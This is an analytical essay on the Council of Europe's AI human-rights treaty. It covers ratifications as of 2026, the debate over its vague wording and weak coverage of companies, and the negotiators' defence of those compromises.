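| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | – |
| 11 February 2025 | – | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | – |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | – |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | – |
| 2 September 2025 | – | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | – |
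| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | – |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | – |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | – |

Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. The European Parliament had consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026).

The database can be slightly out of date. Its change log, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, shows that new entries have taken between four days and a month to appear. No later ratification had been found by early December 2026.

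The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's "first Party", but the treaty does not yet bind the EU or anyone else.

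The United Kingdom, France and Norway had not ratified the treaty by August 2025, and France had not signed it, though some web pages claim otherwise. In an update that month, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by all three countries, among others.

The EU intends to join the treaty without its member states, so France's absence does not mean that it rejects the treaty. In practice, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members must therefore come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join as well. The other Parties may well resist, because if there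 were only four of them with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so each of them has a veto.

Ratification can be slow even when a government supports it. In February 2025, the Swiss government committed to ratifying the convention, and it is now drafting a law with rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. It will not consult on the draft until spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications.

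It is still unclear how far the law will bind companies. According to CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, one option before the government was a minimal version that put stronger duties on the state than on private actors. In February 2026 a government advisory board discussed voluntary industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that by October the government planned to use guidelines and voluntary commitments alongside binding law.

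The Swiss case is evidence against the strongest version of Fanucci's criticism, because the Swiss government read the provisions she calls overbroad and concluded that it had to change its law. Ukraine's declaration supports her view, because Ukraine took the required formal step on companies without committing itself to anything specific.

The small number of ratifications is much weaker evidence either way. States may delay because they take a treaty seriously, and vague duties should, if anything, make it easier to join. It is also too early to tell from the record whether the Convention is enforceable, because no Party has yet had to report, no Conference has met to examine a state's conduct, and nobody has been able to invoke the treaty against a government it binds. Parties have two years to submit a first report, so the EU might not have to submit one until 2029 or later.

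## Whether a weak binding treaty is worth having

Many officials and researchers accept much of what Fanucci said about the Convention's wording but still want states to join it. The main dispute is whether negotiators gave up too much protection to attract more members.

### Critics inside the institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made much the same criticism six months before Fanucci. On 11 March 2024, as the last negotiating session opened, EDPS (2024) warned that the draft's "very high level of generality" and "largely declarative nature" would inevitably lead states to apply it differently, undermining legal certainty. It accepted that the treaty needed some flexibility to fit different legal systems, but feared that the draft would be a missed opportunity.

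The EDPS also wanted "red lines", meaning bans on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks. It argued that these would give developers and users legal certainty, and it suggested following the model of the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention, which has a protocol against human cloning. The final treaty has no such bans. The EDPS had also objected to a treaty that covered only public bodies and those acting for them, and Article 3 partly meets that objection.

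The EDPS had been part of the EU's delegation to the talks, alongside the European Commission. Other parts of the EU were more positive. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, described the finished draft as "an effective legal framework at the global level" in *Text of first legally binding global instrument*.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, adopted its opinion on the draft on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Assembly "warmly" welcomed the text but called the clause on companies "far from ideal for legal certainty" and a "significant loophole". It urged every member state to apply the treaty's principles and obligations fully to companies when ratifying it. It also asked the Conference of the Parties to review how each Party dealt with companies,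 and hoped the Conference's interpretation of the clause would bring progress over time.

The Assembly proposed eleven changes. Among other things, they would have:

- let states restrict the treaty on security or defence grounds only where this was necessary, in place of the existing exemptions;
- added a duty to preserve health and the environment;
- required protection for whistleblowers;
- given national oversight bodies the power to investigate and to act on complaints.

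None of these four changes is in the treaty that ministers adopted a month later.

The Assembly did not try to remove "seek to ensure", although the Conference of INGOs had asked it to. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who wrote the Council of Europe report behind the opinion, agreed that such qualifiers could be seen as undermining legal certainty. But she thought interpretation could help. She saw no reason to treat the duty to protect democracy differently from the duty to protect human rights, and wanted both read in light of the treaty's aim of full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A court or the Conference of the Parties might accept this reading, but a reluctant government could reply that the negotiators deliberately used different words for the two duties.

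Ævarsdóttir also disputed a common defence of vague wording, pointing out that a framework convention can set out individual rights, as the Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities does. She thought the negotiators could have presented privacy and equality as rights without creating new ones.

The objection was widespread, but these critics did not reach it independently, because they had followed the same talks and read each other's submissions. Ævarsdóttir attended several of the Committee on AI's plenary meetings for the Assembly but, like the civil-society observers, could not enter the drafting group. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, another observer, told the committee on 14 March that "imprecise language dilutes commitments" and raised concerns about enforceability and effectiveness. ECNL wrote something very similar in June.

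### The negotiators' defence

David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, valued the treaty mainly as the first binding international agreement on AI. At the session that EuroDIG recorded, he said Canada's job had been to keep the treaty applicable to as many states as possible. He said agreement was hard because treaties usually build on existing national laws, and most countries had no AI law, so the negotiators had to set a standard from scratch.

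Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the talks, added at the same session that most AI systems come from outside the EU, and many from outside Europe. This is a good reason to want the United States, Canada and Japan in the treaty. But those systems come largely from private companies, and the treaty's obligations on states are weakest for private companies. Wide membership therefore does less to control AI makers than Schneider suggests.

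Mario Hernández Ramos, a constitutional lawyer who led Spain's delegation and later chaired the Committee on AI, gives the fullest defence. In *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention* (2025), he argues that the negotiators could agree only on what their legal systems had in common. European human rights law requires states to protect people from abuses by private parties and to keep restrictions on rights proportionate. He says these ideas were absent from the legal systems of several non-European negotiators. The common ground was too general to support detailed rights, so the committee wrote principles that each state could develop at home.

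He describes the choice on companies as one between an imperfect treaty and none. The committee worked by consensus, and this issue nearly ended the talks. Small groups worked on it throughout the final session, and delegations agreed only on the last evening, 14 March 2024. He considers the result much better than leaving the main Western democracies with fragmented national laws, especially since other instruments, such as the EU's AI Act, can regulate companies in more detail.

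Ævarsdóttir's account suggests that the choice was wider than that. Before the final session, delegations had a proposal to apply the treaty fully to companies unless a state opted out under strict conditions. She would have accepted this. The non-European states had no formal vote, but the United Kingdom did, and Hoxtell reports that it supported the American position. A stricter text would have required the United Kingdom to give way or the committee to abandon consensus.

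One of Hernández Ramos's arguments also supports Fanucci. In defending regulation generally, he writes that "suitable and specific rules" provide certainty, and that without them people cannot predict how the authorities will respond. The Convention leaves most of those specific rules to national law, so his defence depends on states writing them. A state with little interest in writing them could use that flexibility to keep its law as it is.

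Peter Kyle, then the United Kingdom's technology minister, went further on the day the treaty opened for signature, telling the Financial Times that it was the first agreement "with real teeth globally", according to a syndicated report on NDTV. A binding treaty is a real advance on earlier international AI principles, which were voluntary. But "teeth" normally means enforcement, and the Convention has no court and no penalties. Kyle was promoting a treaty his government was about to sign, and he did not explain in the published remark what he meant.

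### From opposing the compromises to campaigning for ratification

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a network of policy experts and human rights advocates founded by Marc Rotenberg, had campaigned on many of the same issues as ECNL. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records that in January 2023 it protested with three other organisations against their exclusion from the drafting group. In March 2024 it signed the same open letter as ECNL. In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, after the Assembly's vote, Karine Caunes of its European branch called on ministers to accept the Assembly's recommendations before adopting the treaty.

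CAIDP supported the treaty even though the ministers did not follow the Assembly on the main points. CAIDP's *Endorse the AI Treaty!* asks the public to urge countries to sign and ratify "as soon as possible". It includes endorsements from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Virginia Dignum and from the president of the International Bar Association. Russell calls the treaty "a ground level of agreement", which is a modest and fair claim. The endorsements show that the treaty has respected supporters, but they do not answer the criticism of its wording.

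Rotenberg took part in both the preparatory and negotiating committees. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), he presents the clause on companies as two ways of complying, without the objections that CAIDP had raised a year earlier. He calls implementation and enforcement the next critical steps, and expects to measure progress by ratifications, national oversight, reporting and the work of the Conference of the Parties.

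This does not have to be a change of mind, since an organisation can oppose a compromise while the text is still open and then prefer the result to no treaty. ECNL made a similar choice when it offered to work on implementation, though it was much less enthusiastic. The two differ mainly over how much public praise a flawed treaty deserves.

### The Global Public Policy Institute's study

Hoxtell's study is the most detailed assessment of these compromises. The ENSURED research project published it in November 2025, and the Global Public Policy Institute reissued it in March 2026, according to the institute's page for Hoxtell. He used official documents, press reports, academic work and seven online interviews from July and August 2025. The interviewees were two members of the committee's bureau, a government negotiator, a European Commission official, an AI expert, and one person each from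 civil society and the private sector.

These interviews make the study especially useful for understanding how the compromises came about. But seven people are a small sample, most of them had a stake in the talks, and all were recalling events at least a year old. The study is better evidence of what the negotiators wanted than of what the treaty will achieve.

Hoxtell tests the treaty for robustness (its ability to survive and adapt as politics and technology change), effectiveness (its ability to achieve its aims) and democracy (participation, transparency and accountability).

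He rates the treaty fairly highly on **robustness**. Its principles do not depend on any particular technology, so they should not need amending whenever a new kind of AI appears. Its flexible duties also make it easier for governments with different laws to join and stay. He still sees threats, including the turn in AI politics towards competitiveness and national security, and the Council of Europe's tight budget. Robustness is only partly good for the people the treaty is meant to protect, since a treaty may last because it requires little of its members.

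Hoxtell expects the compromises on companies and national security to weaken the treaty, because they leave gaps where AI most affects rights. He also expects states to apply its general principles unevenly. Some small states may lack the money for proper oversight, while larger ones may choose to do the minimum. Training could reduce these differences. In June 2025, about 100 people from 30 countries attended a course on the HUDERIA method.

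This finding supports Fanucci, but Hoxtell overstates the gap when he writes that the treaty "excludes" private-sector applications. Article 3 covers them, though only loosely.

The record on democracy is mixed. The committee admitted 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry, though not to the drafting group. China, India and Russia were absent, and few states from the Global South took part. But any state can apply to join, and the Conference of the Parties could give civil society a way to scrutinise governments if its rules allow it.

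Hoxtell also found that companies' attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft appeared. Interviewees explained that companies had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Companies may have had little reason to worry even about a strong treaty, because treaties normally bind states. But their loss of interest fits Fanucci's complaint that the private sector got off lightly.

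### Which compromises brought in more members

Defenders of the treaty usually argue that its broad wording attracted more states. Hoxtell's account supports this argument where the treaty's coverage of companies is concerned. American negotiators said they could sign only if each state could choose whether to apply the treaty to its private sector, because they had no authority from Congress to promise more. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover the private sector fully by default, but it did not prevail.

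The positions were reversed on national security. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments that abuse human rights would have to accept limits on their security services before they could join. The United States gave way to the Commission, which had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this. The AI Act was already heading towards a similar exemption for national security.

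The security exemption was therefore mainly a concession to European governments, not a way to attract Washington. This makes it harder to defend than the clause on companies, at least as a way of extending the treaty beyond Europe. Hoxtell believes the exemption made the treaty acceptable to more states, but the only objection to wider coverage he describes in any detail is the EU's.

### What each side would need to show

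Defenders of a broad treaty believe it can bring in many states and become stricter later. They would first need to show that states outside Europe will ratify it, and none has done so yet. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump and warns that other governments may follow the American example. He thinks that if only European states join, the treaty could become a European instrument with global ambitions but little legitimacy.

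They would also need to show that membership changes what governments do. For example, the treaty might lead Japan to require its ministries to test AI systems for bias, or Canada to create a new complaints procedure. A government that ratified it and then reported that its existing laws were sufficient would increase the membership without protecting anyone further. The same applies to Stoyanova's argument that abstract duties need not be weak, since such duties help people only if states act on them.

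Finally, the defenders would need to show that Parties will tighten the rules. Supporters often cite the Council of Europe's earlier treaties. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger AI treaty, noted in 2024 that the committees overseeing the cybercrime and data protection conventions had helped make those treaties global benchmarks. Rotenberg counts 76 parties to the cybercrime convention and 55 to the data protection convention.

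These precedents show that Council of Europe treaties can spread, but they give less support for vague wording. The cybercrime convention requires states to criminalise specific acts, such as hacking, and has still attracted members from around the world. Governments also had a strong reason to join it, because it helps their police obtain evidence from abroad. The AI Convention mainly restricts what governments may do, so they have less to gain from it. The data protection convention is a closer parallel, but it was not modernised until 2018, 37 years after it opened for signature.

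Protocols, which are additional agreements that bind only the states that accept them, could be a quicker way to tighten the treaty. Willing states could agree on bans or firmer duties for companies without driving others away. The biomedicine convention that the EDPS cited used a protocol to ban human cloning. In a companion policy brief, GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell suggests that the Conference of the Parties could adopt protocols or guidance. He also urges the EU to press for published compliance reports and a review of each state's performance. He acknowledges that strict reporting might put off new members, so the conflict between strong rules and wide membership will continue after the treaty takes effect.

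Those who wanted a stricter text would need to show that enough states would have joined it, and that it would have protected people who lack protection now. The first is plausible, because the treaty needs only five ratifications, and Norway and the EU have both chosen to apply its main chapters to companies. The second is harder to show, because the states most willing to accept firm rules tend to have them already. A strict treaty would have added little to the AI Act for most people in the EU. It could have done more for people in countries such as Georgia and Armenia, which belong to the Council of Europe but not the EU, provided that their governments still joined.

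The most informative test will be what Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom do. All three have signed and supported the flexible approach to companies. If they ratify and change their practice, the defenders can fairly claim that flexibility protected people whom a stricter treaty would not have reached. If they and the United States stay out, the negotiators will have weakened the text for the sake of states that never joined.
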